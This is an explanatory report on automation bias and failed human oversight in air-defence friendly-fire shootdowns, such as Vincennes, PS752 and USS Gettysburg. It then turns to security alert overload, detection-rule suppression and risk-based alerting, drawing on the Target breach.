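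Major General Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, was less interested in assigning blame than in how his branch had reached the point where such accidents were almost inevitable. When he asked about boredom and panic, he also complained about operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley takes the minute of panic to mean the crew's scramble to understand a situation that the computer had been handling for them. He doubts that any amount of urging can prepare people for it, and thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to demand that people reliably supervise a complex automated system.

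### What changed and what did not

The most drastic change came immediately after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations in the war, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. After that, they needed specific approval from an Air Force controller to fire.

The restriction gave the decision to fire to people with a wider view of the sky than the crew that attacked the Tornado had. It also required a conversation before firing, and there was often no time for one. Hawley says the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight against ballistic missiles. Iraq fired no more of them at areas that Patriot was defending, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar limits still applied.

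The officer who reviewed the RAF board's findings recommended a new IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The US Army came to accept that Patriot could be wrong. It added incidents like those of 2003 to training, taught operators to question the system's classifications, and gave more people oversight of each engagement. It also developed a battalion-level fire coordination centre, modelled on a warship's combat information centre, because it no longer thought two people in a van were enough to run an engagement.

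Hawley's team observed a test of the new centre and a software update in 2005 and 2006. Soldiers completed the scheduled training events but did not reach the required standard. During the test, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and conditions that could lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the existing training standard provided.

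The request to release the software mostly omitted these problems. Hawley attributes this partly to a difference in authority. When a test reveals a hardware fault, the programme's managers must produce a plan to fix it, and an independent evaluator monitors their progress. The evaluator had no such power over the commands responsible for training, so defects in the crew's preparation could be reported without anyone having to correct them.

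More than a decade after the shootdowns, Hawley reported that training was not much longer and that the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In later software tests, crews made the same kinds of mistake when events did not follow the script.

### Does poor training make a system fully automatic?

Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Kahn and colleagues quote him as saying this of a semi-automatic system. That is a stronger claim, because a semi-automatic system needs a person's approval for every shot.

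One way to test whether a crew is checking the machine's recommendations is to compare how often it approves correct ones with how often it approves wrong ones. A crew that approves 95% of both adds almost nothing to the identification. If it approves 95% of the correct recommendations but only 20% of the wrong ones, it is a safeguard, even though it agrees with the machine most of the time.

The Tornado shootdown supports Hawley's argument, because the crew's approval delayed the missile but did not correct the identification. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification. The RAF board's account of a crew that chose to launch fits that description.

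The F/A-18 case fits this pattern less well. A fully automatic system with ready launchers would have fired without waiting for an order, but this one waited for the director. People controlled the timing of the launch but used that control without understanding its effect. Better training or a clearer command might have prevented the mistake.

The combat record includes only the shots crews fired, so it cannot show how often they caught the machine's errors. Crews who saw two false missile tracks during the war and fired on both would have caused the same aircraft losses as crews who saw twenty and rejected eighteen, although the second group would have caught 90% of the errors. Hawley's later tests suggest that crews without enough training kept missing such errors, but the software and command arrangements were also new and could have contributed. A fairer experiment would give crews with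 different amounts of training the same mixture of true and false tracks in a simulator.

"Inadequately trained" also needs qualifying, because the RAF board described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, though in recognising generic threats rather than false alarms or the threats particular to Iraq. More hours of the same training might only have made them quicker to fire. Training also could not have given them the view of the surrounding airspace that the missing communications equipment would have provided. A crew needs both practice at rejecting the machine's advice and independent evidence for doing so.

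### The Navy's approach with Aegis

The U.S. Navy's Aegis system can also find, track and engage aircraft and missiles with little human help. Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compare it with Patriot to show that two organisations can use similar automation very differently.

| Function | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | Three separate functions: IFF challenges in a set area, assigning identities, and removing false tracks | One automatic mode |
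| Machine recommends, person fires | "Auto SM" | Semi-automatic mode |
| Machine fires unless a person stops it | "Auto-Special" | Automatic mode |

A ship's crew can switch on the three identification functions separately, which gives it more opportunities to influence the process before anyone has to decide whether to fire. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Kahn and colleagues describe the result as a bias towards the human, in contrast to the Army's bias towards the system.

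The evidence for the Navy's attitude comes partly from a 1991 training manual, which warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and recommends sending aircraft to look at a contact that does not reply. But the manual also says crews must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives. A crew following that instruction could distrust the equipment and still fire on the Tornado.

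Navy and Army crews also differ in more than attitude. A cruiser's control room has more people than a Patriot battery's shelter, and usually more sources of information. The Army's new fire coordination centre borrowed that arrangement, which suggests that some of the Navy's advantage lies in staffing and communications. Human judgement also has not kept Aegis ships from hitting the wrong aircraft. The crew of USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 although Aegis had correctly shown it climbing, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes a more recent loss to a combination of failures, some systemic.

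## Shootdowns in which people made the wrong identification

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the software mislabelled the aircraft and people accepted the label. On the American cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, the Aegis system correctly measured an Iranian airliner's altitude as it climbed, but the crew told the captain it was descending, and he fired. If people under pressure can misread correct data, requiring a person's approval is not a sufficient safeguard.

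### The last seven minutes of Iran Air 655

*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) reconstructs the engagement for the U.S. Navy from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The tapes record what most operators had on their displays, but not what the captain and his two closest advisers did at theirs.

On the morning of 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz after some had fired at its helicopter. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport for both airliners and military aircraft, and commanders had warned of an attack over the 4 July holiday weekend. Captains also knew the danger of waiting too long, because an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark the year before.

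Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late.

| Time (UTC) | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude | Events on Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | – | Radar detects the aircraft; an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | An operator sees a military IFF code and reports a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The ship tells its commander it will fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge him |
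| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Altitude reports are still correct, but an operator soon begins to report a descent |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

All 290 people on board died. The tapes show a steady climb from take-off to impact, a final speed of about 385 knots, and only the kind of IFF code that civilian aircraft use. But after the engagement, the ship's crew reported that the aircraft had been descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots and using a military code. The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had also seen the aircraft climbing.

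Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first wrongly told the public that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour, between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. His account probably came from the ship's report, because the speed the ship gave, 445 knots, is about 512 miles per hour.

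### How a stray signal became an F-14

The military code was a real signal, but it almost certainly came from another aircraft. The ship's identification supervisor had set his IFF equipment to show replies from the area around the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas. That area did not move with the aircraft, and he did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that the signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport, because the weather that day let radio signals travel unusually far.

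The code matched one that Iranian F-14s had used, but it appeared only once. The main Aegis computer, which attached each reply to a particular track, never recorded that code for the airliner. The ship's equipment had therefore produced two different readings, and the crew acted on the less reliable one.

An operator then labelled the track "F-14" on one of the large screens, so anyone who looked up afterwards saw a person's guess beside the radar data. On a military distress frequency, the ship also began addressing its warnings to an "Iranian F-14". On the civilian frequency, it warned an "unknown aircraft" at a given speed and course, which did not make clear to a pilot that the message was for him. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to that frequency, because he was climbing and talking to two sets of air traffic controllers.

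The pilot's silence seemed to the crew to support the F-14 label, but a busy airliner pilot was also likely to stay silent. The aircraft's failure to turn away when the ship pointed its fire-control radar at it seemed to support the label too, but airliners normally carry nothing that can detect such a radar. Evidence that fits a friendly aircraft about as well as an enemy one should barely change anyone's mind, even if there is a lot of it.

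The commander of the American task force approved the engagement on condition that Vincennes first warn the aircraft. He had no usable live data link to the ship, so he could not independently verify what its crew told him.

The crew's first guess, that the aircraft was an F-14, was plausible by a rough count of recent flights. Most of the commercial flights that crossed one nearby control area, at least 1,775 in a week, never came near an American ship. Of the ten civilian flights due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, only Flight 655 was to cross the Gulf, and it ran twice a week. In the two weeks or so before the shootdown, it would have flown about four times, while American ships had challenged seven Iranian F-14s. The crew's more serious mistake was to keep their first guess for the next four minutes while the aircraft climbed like an airliner.

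People had also handled many similar encounters without a shootdown. Between 2 June and 2 July, American ships in the region issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial aircraft. A challenge could still be dangerous. On 8 June a British Airways pilot landing at Dubai obeyed USS Halyburton's order to turn and nearly hit another civilian aircraft.

### Scenario fulfilment

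After the hearings, the Navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why the crew's memories differed so much from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced of what is happening will unconsciously reject information that does not fit, or perceive it wrongly.

On Vincennes, the tactical information coordinator made most of the reports that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown its altitude rising. He was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14. He worried that the gun battle was distracting his superiors, and he repeated his reports whenever the voice circuit was free, reportedly shouting by the end.

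Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation. The coordinator may have called out only the distance, which others heard as altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers on his display. The aircraft was between 12,000 and 13,000 feet as it closed from 12 miles to 10, so someone expecting a dive could have heard "twelve, eleven, ten" as thousands of feet. If they did, their expectations were enough to create the error, and the coordinator need not have misperceived anything. The inquiry could not determine which explanation was right.

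Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Crowe doubted that they had all reached that conclusion independently. Some of their evidence also came from after the shot. One operator's figure of 7,800 feet at six miles matched the height of the wreckage 33 seconds after the missile hit. The airline pilots in Mosier and Skitka's simulator made the same kind of memory error.

The captain's main adviser on air defence passed on the false reports without checking the altitude display in front of him. He later said he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought a glance would have exposed the error and issued a letter of censure. Crowe replied that officers in battle cannot recheck every piece of data, and the Secretary of Defense ordered Crist to withdraw the letter.

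They also disagreed about whether the error mattered. Crist thought the report of a dive might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it settled the captain's decision. Crist has the better case, because the captain, Will Rogers, had held fire at 20 miles when the ship had detected no radio emissions that would identify a fighter. The first false report of a descent reached him 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, and he later gave falling altitude as one of his reasons. But Crowe was right that a correct report would not have ruled out an attack, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have dived at the ship.

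The crew of the frigate Sides is the nearest thing to a comparison group. They saw that the aircraft was climbing and had a civilian IFF code, and two of them remembered identifying it as a regular flight that sailors nicknamed "Haj". Their captain judged it harmless, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship and because the Navy thought F-14s had little ability to attack ships. But Sides was not in a gun battle, and its crew gave these accounts after they knew what the aircraft was. The ship's tactical officer did not remember hearing about the "Haj" identification, so the correct identification may not have reached even the people in charge of the ship.

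Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. This is a good argument for checking altitude against the Aegis data, but a weaker one for letting a machine decide whether to fire, because Aegis could not tell an F-14 from an Airbus. Software programmed to fire on any unidentified aircraft that approached without answering would also have shot down Flight 655.

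### PS752 and the misaligned radar

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran's air defence units were expecting retaliation for the missiles Iran had fired at American bases in Iraq hours earlier. World of Aviation reports that Iran had raised its alert level at about 4 am and required the military to approve departures. The military cleared Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 at 6:10. An Iranian missile unit shot the airliner down about five minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

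Iran's Civil Aviation Organisation described the first mistake in a *Factual Report* published in July 2020. The missile unit had not realigned its radar correctly after moving, so the operator saw every direction as 107 degrees greater than it was.

At 02:43:56 UTC, the operator detected a target at 250 degrees, roughly west-south-west, on a course of 52 degrees, roughly north-east. Subtracting the 107-degree misalignment from both readings puts the aircraft to the south-east, flying north-west. The airliner was leaving Tehran, but according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020), the misalignment led military personnel to mistake it for a hostile aircraft or missile approaching the city.

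The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre but could not get through. At 02:44:41, 45 seconds after detecting it, he fired a missile without having received a reply, according to the Iranian report quoted in OPSGROUP's *UIA flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors*. The aircraft had done nothing unusual and was transmitting its identity normally. WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020) adds that Iranian procedure did not allow a unit to fire without an explicit order. The operator kept tracking the aircraft and fired a second missile.

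Nominally, the system required human decisions at two levels, with one person recognising the threat and another approving the shot. The failed call should have stopped the engagement, but the operator went ahead without approval.

Iran published its final report in March 2021. In *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, a forensic team set up by the Canadian government objected that the report examined only the operator's part in the military failure and treated command and control as outside its scope. Iran also gave no information about how well it had trained or supervised the operator, or what steps he had taken to establish whether the aircraft was civilian.

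Iran said that a civil-military coordination centre had access to civilian radar and flight data for PS752. The Canadian Forensic Team's *Command and Control Failures* points out that Iran did not show whether anyone had sent those data to the missile unit or its commanders. If nobody had, the operator lacked information that could have corrected the misaligned radar.

The Forensic Team also found no evidence that jamming had blocked the operator's call. Iranian officials had suggested that the communications system was overloaded. The team thought this could mean either that messages were not getting through or that commanders had more messages than they could process. In the second case, the volume of messages would have removed the check on the operator's judgement, but Iran has published too little to establish whether this happened.

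Ukraine distrusted Iran's account before the final report. SBS's *Iran says 'human error' to blame for downing of Ukrainian passenger plane* quotes an anonymous senior Ukrainian official who called the July 2020 account "not particularly credible" because Iran had changed its story too often. Iran had at first denied shooting down the aircraft.

The objections do not disprove the 107-degree error, and the Canadian team worked with a misalignment of 105 degrees. Even if Iran's figure is right, the error explains only the apparent direction of flight, not why the operator ruled out an airliner, why his superiors did not notice that the radar was misaligned, or why he fired without an order.

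### USS Gettysburg and equipment that the watch thought was working

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two U.S. Navy F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one fighter after its two crew members had ejected, and the second missed the other fighter by one or two aircraft lengths. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire on it, according to Air Force Times.

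Houthi forces in Yemen had launched drones and anti-ship cruise missiles that night after American air strikes, sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected. The crew mistook the first F/A-18 for one of those missiles. Unlike the Vincennes crew, they had poor data.

The ship's IFF had failed intermittently for weeks. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was also unreliable and had gone down for about three hours that evening. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the engagements so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar, TWZ reports.

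The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so the two F/A-18s appeared as "unknown". The faults and the mistaken belief made each other more dangerous, because the sailors had little reason to suspect that an aircraft that did not reply to IFF was friendly.

Knowing about the IFF fault mattered because the meaning of a missing reply depends on how often IFF fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the crew initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a track is an enemy missile, and that an enemy missile never sends a friendly reply. If IFF fails to get a reply from only 2% of friendly aircraft, silence raises the chance of a missile to about 85%. If it fails half the time, silence raises the chance to only about 18%. A crew that thinks the failure rate is 2% when it is really 50% will greatly overestimate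 the danger.

Some of the people who could have corrected these beliefs hardly knew how the ship worked with the rest of the group. Gettysburg was responsible for the strike group's air defence, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had not helped plan the air strikes. In *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for colleagues speaking up firmly when something looks wrong.

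A military lawyer was the first on the strike group's staff to notice a sign of the mistake, seeing symbols for friendly aircraft where the display had shown a hostile missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the staff's battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ says that calls for a ceasefire went unheard or were ignored. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, so an order after five minutes could only have prevented further shots.

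Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (Breaking Defense, 2025). They also blamed people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The shootdown therefore involved automation bias as well as human misidentification.

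The Navy had judged Captain Rogers of Vincennes by a more lenient standard. Fogarty found that he had acted prudently on the information he was given, although some of it was wrong. The Gettysburg investigators measured their captain's decision against all the information available to him, and thought he could have understood and reduced the equipment problems beforehand. Their standard gives captains a stronger reason to find faults before a battle, but it can also make them responsible for problems that other people created or failed to report. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk accumulated in the strike group.

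A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, not only Gettysburg. The Navy said it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis after the incident. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials still considered the shootdown preventable despite the pressure of combat.

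### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, three U.S. F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. American officials initially blamed Kuwaiti air defences but did not say whether the missiles had come from the ground or the air.

Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that unnamed sources later told reporters a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Officials had not confirmed this account when Ryan wrote. A former fighter pilot quoted in NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* found the incident perplexing, because a pilot on an air defence mission should begin with an IFF challenge.

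Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that data from the Congressional Research Service still listed the losses as friendly fire in September. No published inquiry has established whether IFF failed, what the pilot saw or how many alerts he had received, so there is no basis for attributing the losses to alert fatigue.

### What more time would have changed

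The three cases with detailed accounts differ in how much time people had and in whether the machine's data could have corrected them.

| | Vincennes | PS752 | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About 7 minutes from detection to impact; the captain knew of the aircraft for about 3 minutes 40 seconds before deciding | 45 seconds from detection to launch | Two launches within about a minute, after weeks of equipment faults |
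| Machine data | Correct altitude and civilian code, plus one stray military code | Directions wrong by 105 to 107 degrees | Faulty IFF, unreliable Link 16 and reduced radar coverage |
| Expectation | An Iranian air attack in support of the gunboats | American retaliation | More Houthi missiles, and no friendly aircraft still in the air |
| Chances to stop | A colleague's warning that it might be an airliner; the altitude display | The failed call for approval; the decision to fire a second missile | Ceasefire calls; the interval before the second launch |

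More time helps only if it brings evidence that could change the decision and somebody is free to consider it. The Vincennes crew had already had such evidence for several minutes. Another minute would have brought the airliner within four miles of the ship, and the crew might have spent that minute listening to more false reports that it was diving. Checking the altitude display would have taken a few seconds. Relief from the gun battle would probably have helped the captain more than extra time with the same distractions.

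With a few more minutes, the operator who shot down PS752 might have reached the coordination centre. The extra time would not have corrected his radar, which somebody needed to check when the unit arrived at its new position. He was also not allowed to fire without an order, and following that rule required no extra time.

Gettysburg's crew would probably have discovered their mistake by waiting, since the F/A-18s were about to land on the carrier. But they thought they were seeing a cruise missile, which can leave a crew only about a minute to respond. A crew that always waited to see whether an aircraft landed would eventually let a real missile through. Training with the carrier and telling the watch about the faulty IFF in the preceding days would have helped them most.

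Fogarty also recommended several changes to make before the next emergency. He asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to make the IFF equipment follow the aircraft an operator had selected. He suggested live missile exercises in which some of the incoming drones would fly like airliners, with civilian IFF codes, close to simulated attackers. Crews would then practise holding fire against an approaching aircraft that might not answer.

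## What a security team does with more alerts than it can read

The crew of USS Vincennes misjudged an aircraft that several people were watching. A security operations centre (SOC) can make the same kind of mistake, but it can also miss an attack because nobody opens the alert. How often that happens depends on how many alerts arrive, how long each takes to review and how many analysts are on shift.

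Suppose 960 alerts arrive each day and an analyst needs 15 minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take 240 hours, but ten analysts working eight hours each have only 80. They can read 320 alerts, so the other 640, or two thirds, go unread. These numbers are invented, but 320 is close to the 300 alerts a day that Wu and colleagues estimate for a team of ten.

If the team handled alerts in order and never discarded any, its backlog would grow by two days' work every day. An alert that arrived after a week would wait 14 days. An overloaded team therefore always drops alerts, even if nobody has decided which ones to drop.

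### Waiting times rise before the team reaches capacity

Hiring just enough analysts to handle the average workload would not solve the problem, because alerts arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. A queue forms in busy hours and shrinks only when the team has time to spare, and analysts cannot use quiet hours to get ahead on alerts that have not arrived.

For one analyst, with alerts arriving at random and taking varying amounts of time, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the analyst opens an alert:

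average wait = S × ρ/(1 − ρ)

S is the average time per alert and ρ is the share of the analyst's time that alerts take up. The wait rises steeply because the formula divides by the spare time, 1 − ρ. When an analyst goes from 90% to 95% busy, the spare time halves, so the wait roughly doubles. The table uses 15 minutes per alert. It also gives the wait for three analysts who share a queue, which is about the number that ten eight-hour shifts provide around the clock.

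| Share of time busy | Average wait, one analyst | Average wait, three analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 min | 2 min |
| 80% | 1 h | 16 min |
| 90% | 2 h 15 min | 41 min |
| 95% | 4 h 45 min | 1 h 31 min |
| 99% | 24 h 45 min | 8 h 11 min |

When the three analysts are busy 90% of the time, the average alert waits 41 minutes, longer than the 29 minutes that CrowdStrike gives as the average time for an intruder to spread to another machine. When they are idle for a fifth of the day, the average wait falls to 16 minutes, though a manager might mistake that idle time for a sign that the team has too many people.

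If analysts take alerts in order of arrival, an urgent one waits as long as a trivial one. Suppose one alert in 20 is urgent and a single analyst is busy 90% of the time. Taking urgent alerts first cuts their average wait from 135 minutes to about 14. Most of the remaining wait is the time the analyst needs to finish the alert already open. The other alerts wait only about six minutes longer, so the trade-off is well worth making if the analyst can recognise an urgent alert before opening it.

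### Ranking, grouping and closing alerts

Security teams usually judge an alert's urgency by the severity label that the detection rule's writer gave the rule. Sorting by this label changes which alerts go unread, but not how many, so an attack whose steps all have low severity labels could stay in the unread two thirds every day. Ndichu and colleagues list skimming by severity among the habits that analysts adopt under pressure and that leave blind spots for skilled attackers. A rule's writer also cannot know every network it will run on. Uetz and colleagues staged an attack on one company's servers and found that ranking the servers' alerts by severity did no better than a random order.

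Grouping related alerts reduces the number of separate decisions. If the 960 alerts form 240 groups, the team has 20 minutes for each. But a group usually takes longer to judge than a single alert, and at 25 minutes each the team would again fall behind. Grouping can also hide an attack. An analyst who recognises the first few alerts in a group as harmless may close the whole group and miss a real attack near the end. If the software groups alerts by machine, an intruder who moves between machines will produce several small groups that look unrelated.

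Raising a detector's threshold removes the alerts with the weakest evidence, but the detector then misses some attacks. It also removes signs that mean little on their own but would reveal an attack when combined.

Analysts can also close alerts in bulk, for example by selecting several hundred from the same rule and giving one reason for all of them. They will nearly always be right to do so. But if one alert in 10,000 is real and the team closes its 640 unread alerts this way every day, it will discard a real one about once every 16 days and may never find out. Bulk closing also makes the SOC's figures look better, because closing an alert counts as a decision. The uninvestigated rate falls from two thirds to zero, although nobody has read any more alerts.

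When analysts close alerts in bulk, the alerts stay on file, where an investigator can find them later. But a suppression rule stops the detector from raising a given kind of alert, so there is nothing in the queue to review.

### How suppression rules accumulate

A suppression rule is often an exclusion, a condition in a detection rule that specifies when not to raise an alert. For example, one detection rule raises an alert when an important scheduled task in Windows is deleted, as an intruder might do to disable security software. Upgrades of Microsoft's Defender antivirus also delete and recreate some of these tasks, so each upgrade set off an alert. In 2022 a maintainer excluded every account whose name ends in a dollar sign, which marks accounts that belong to machines rather than people. This stopped the false alerts, but an intruder using a machine account could then delete the tasks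 without setting off the rule.

In *The Exclusion Ratchet* (August 2026), Dhananjeyan and Kumaran measured what happens to such exclusions over time. They studied SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use and that keeps a dated record of every change. Companies rarely publish their own rules, because these show attackers what the company can and cannot see.

The study covered 8,234 revisions that changed what a rule detects, across 2,355 rules and about nine years. A program compared each version of a rule with the previous one and counted a suppression when the exclusions had grown and the rest of the rule had not expanded. Maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. By the end of the period, 481 rules had more exclusions than they started with and 37 had fewer. The average number of net added exclusions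 per rule rose from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 by 2026.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after somebody added them. Of the 203 removals they could date, about three quarters happened within the first year. They suggest that people usually review a rule because it has raised an alert, so an exclusion stops the alerts that would lead someone to reconsider it. The timing fits this explanation, but they did not test it directly.

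They also checked whether maintainers removed exclusions sooner when a rule was the only one in the collection for a particular attack technique. They found no difference, but only 71 exclusions were on such rules, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

Some exclusions are easy for an attacker to exploit. A program without special privileges could match 64.1% of the excluded file names and locations by choosing its own file name, while 33.0% required permission to write to a protected folder. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran observed no attackers, but they cite an earlier experiment in which researchers evaded nearly half of a set of widely used rules in a live company network.

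One detection rule raises an alert when a program loads a Windows component for managing backup copies. Backup software does this, and so does ransomware just before it encrypts a disk. In October 2022 the rule's maintainers excluded everything in the two main folders for installed programs. They left a comment asking users to replace this with exclusions for the specific programs they run, but the exclusion was unchanged three and a half years later. An intruder needs administrator rights to put a file in those folders, but can then run it from there without triggering the rule.

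The study covers a shared collection of rules, and a working SOC may delete some of those exclusions and add many of its own. The study also cannot show that an exclusion is wrong, because the exclusion should stay if a company still uses the software that caused the false alerts. The counts are approximate. One author checked a sample of 120 revisions by hand and could not decide about 27 of them. Of the rest, 83% were genuine suppressions, which would reduce the total of 1,642 to about 1,360. The study probably underestimates how long exclusions last, because its program sometimes recorded the removal of a different exclusion as the removal of the one it was following.

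Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose giving each exclusion a review date and warning maintainers when they narrow the only rule for a technique. For existing exclusions, they recommend starting with those that are both broad and easy to match. These account for 657 of the 5,336 file names and locations (12.3%). A SOC could review that many in a few weeks, but an instruction to recheck everything would probably be left in the backlog.

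### Risk-based alerting

Suppression removes weak signs one kind at a time. Risk-based alerting keeps them but alerts a person only when several concern the same user or machine. Each sign adds points to a running score for that user or machine, and the software raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

Uetz and colleagues describe a computer on which, within a day, a PDF reader crashes, somebody creates a new user account and an unusual amount of data leaves the network. If these events are worth 20, 30 and 40 points and the threshold is 75, none would cause an alert alone, but their total of 90 would. An analyst then reviews one case that suggests malicious software and data theft, instead of three alerts that each have a likely innocent explanation.

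Practitioners have used the method since 2018, particularly customers of Splunk, which sells software for searching security records. One organisation reported that the share of its alerts that were real rose from 7% to 33%. Most of the evidence came from such reports until Uetz and colleagues published their evaluation in September 2026.

They tested a version that scores each alert using the others around it and then ranks them, so analysts can work down the list until they run out of time. The tests used eight sets of alerts, seven from simulated networks and one from a real company with a simulated attack. The table gives the average quality of each ranking, on the scale where 0.5 is a random order and 1 is perfect.

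| What raises an alert's score | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Different rules raising alerts on the same machine within about an hour | 0.87 |
| Many alerts on the same machine within about a minute | 0.81 |
| A high severity label | 0.72 |
| Alerts that do not recur at regular times | 0.57 |
| A kind of alert that is rare | 0.48 |
| All five combined | 0.92 |

The test of the combined ranking on each set of alerts used weights taken from the other seven sets, so the result does not come from fitting the weights to the alerts used to test them.

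The gain was largest where true alerts were scarce. In one set, 44 of 9,186 alerts were true. An analyst who read only the top tenth would have found 43 of them with the combined ranking and about 29 with severity ranking. In another set, where 51 of 1,819 alerts were true, the analyst would have found 50 with the combined ranking and about 8 with severity ranking. Even with the combined ranking, the analyst would have read about 20 false alerts for each true one in the first set.

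The best version of the method scores each alert using alerts from both before and after it, so with a one-hour window it has to wait 30 minutes, slightly longer than CrowdStrike's average for an intruder to spread. Two of the five measures used a one-day window, which would require a 12-hour wait, but leaving them out made little difference. A version that used only earlier alerts could rank each one at once, but its average quality fell to 0.75. Uetz and colleagues call this loss manageable, but it removes most of the advantage over severity ranking, which scored 0.72. A SOC could rank each alert immediately and move it up the list as related alerts arrive, though an intruder who spreads quickly would still have a head start.

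An attacker who knows about the scoring can leave long gaps between steps so that they fall into different time windows. Uetz and colleagues reply that this is harder because a single step often sets off several rules at once. An attacker can also set off many alerts on another machine as a distraction, but that would work against most ranking methods.

True alerts were far more common in these sets than in a real SOC. They made up about 0.5% to 98% of the alerts, depending on the set, compared with 0.01% at the Illinois centre. This could matter most for the poor result on rarity, because when most alerts come from an attack, the rare ones are often harmless. Ranking by rarity was nearly perfect on the set with the smallest share of true alerts, but worse than chance on the set with the next smallest.

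No analysts took part in the evaluation, so it measured the order of the queue but not fatigue. If analysts do not trust the ranking, they may keep checking the alerts at the bottom, and the SOC will save less time than expected from the figures.

### Target, 2013

In November and December 2013, intruders stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. The main official account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Committee staff compiled it from press reports, expert analyses and testimony before Target had finished its own investigation.

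The intruders got into Target's network on 12 November, probably with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and put software on the tills to copy card details. On 30 November they installed a second program to send the data out, and Target's FireEye detection system raised an alert. It raised more when the intruders updated the program around midnight on 2 December, the day the data transfers began. Antivirus software had also flagged the same server around 28 November.

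Target's security staff had about two days between the first FireEye alert and the start of the theft, far more time to decide than most teams can expect. But Target's executives testified that they did not know of the breach until the Justice Department contacted the company on 12 December. Target removed most of the malicious software three days later.

FireEye's system could have deleted the program automatically, but Target had switched that function off, so the alerts had no effect unless somebody acted on them. Two experts quoted in *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers also switched it off, because the system sometimes mistook harmless data for malware and could halt email and web traffic.

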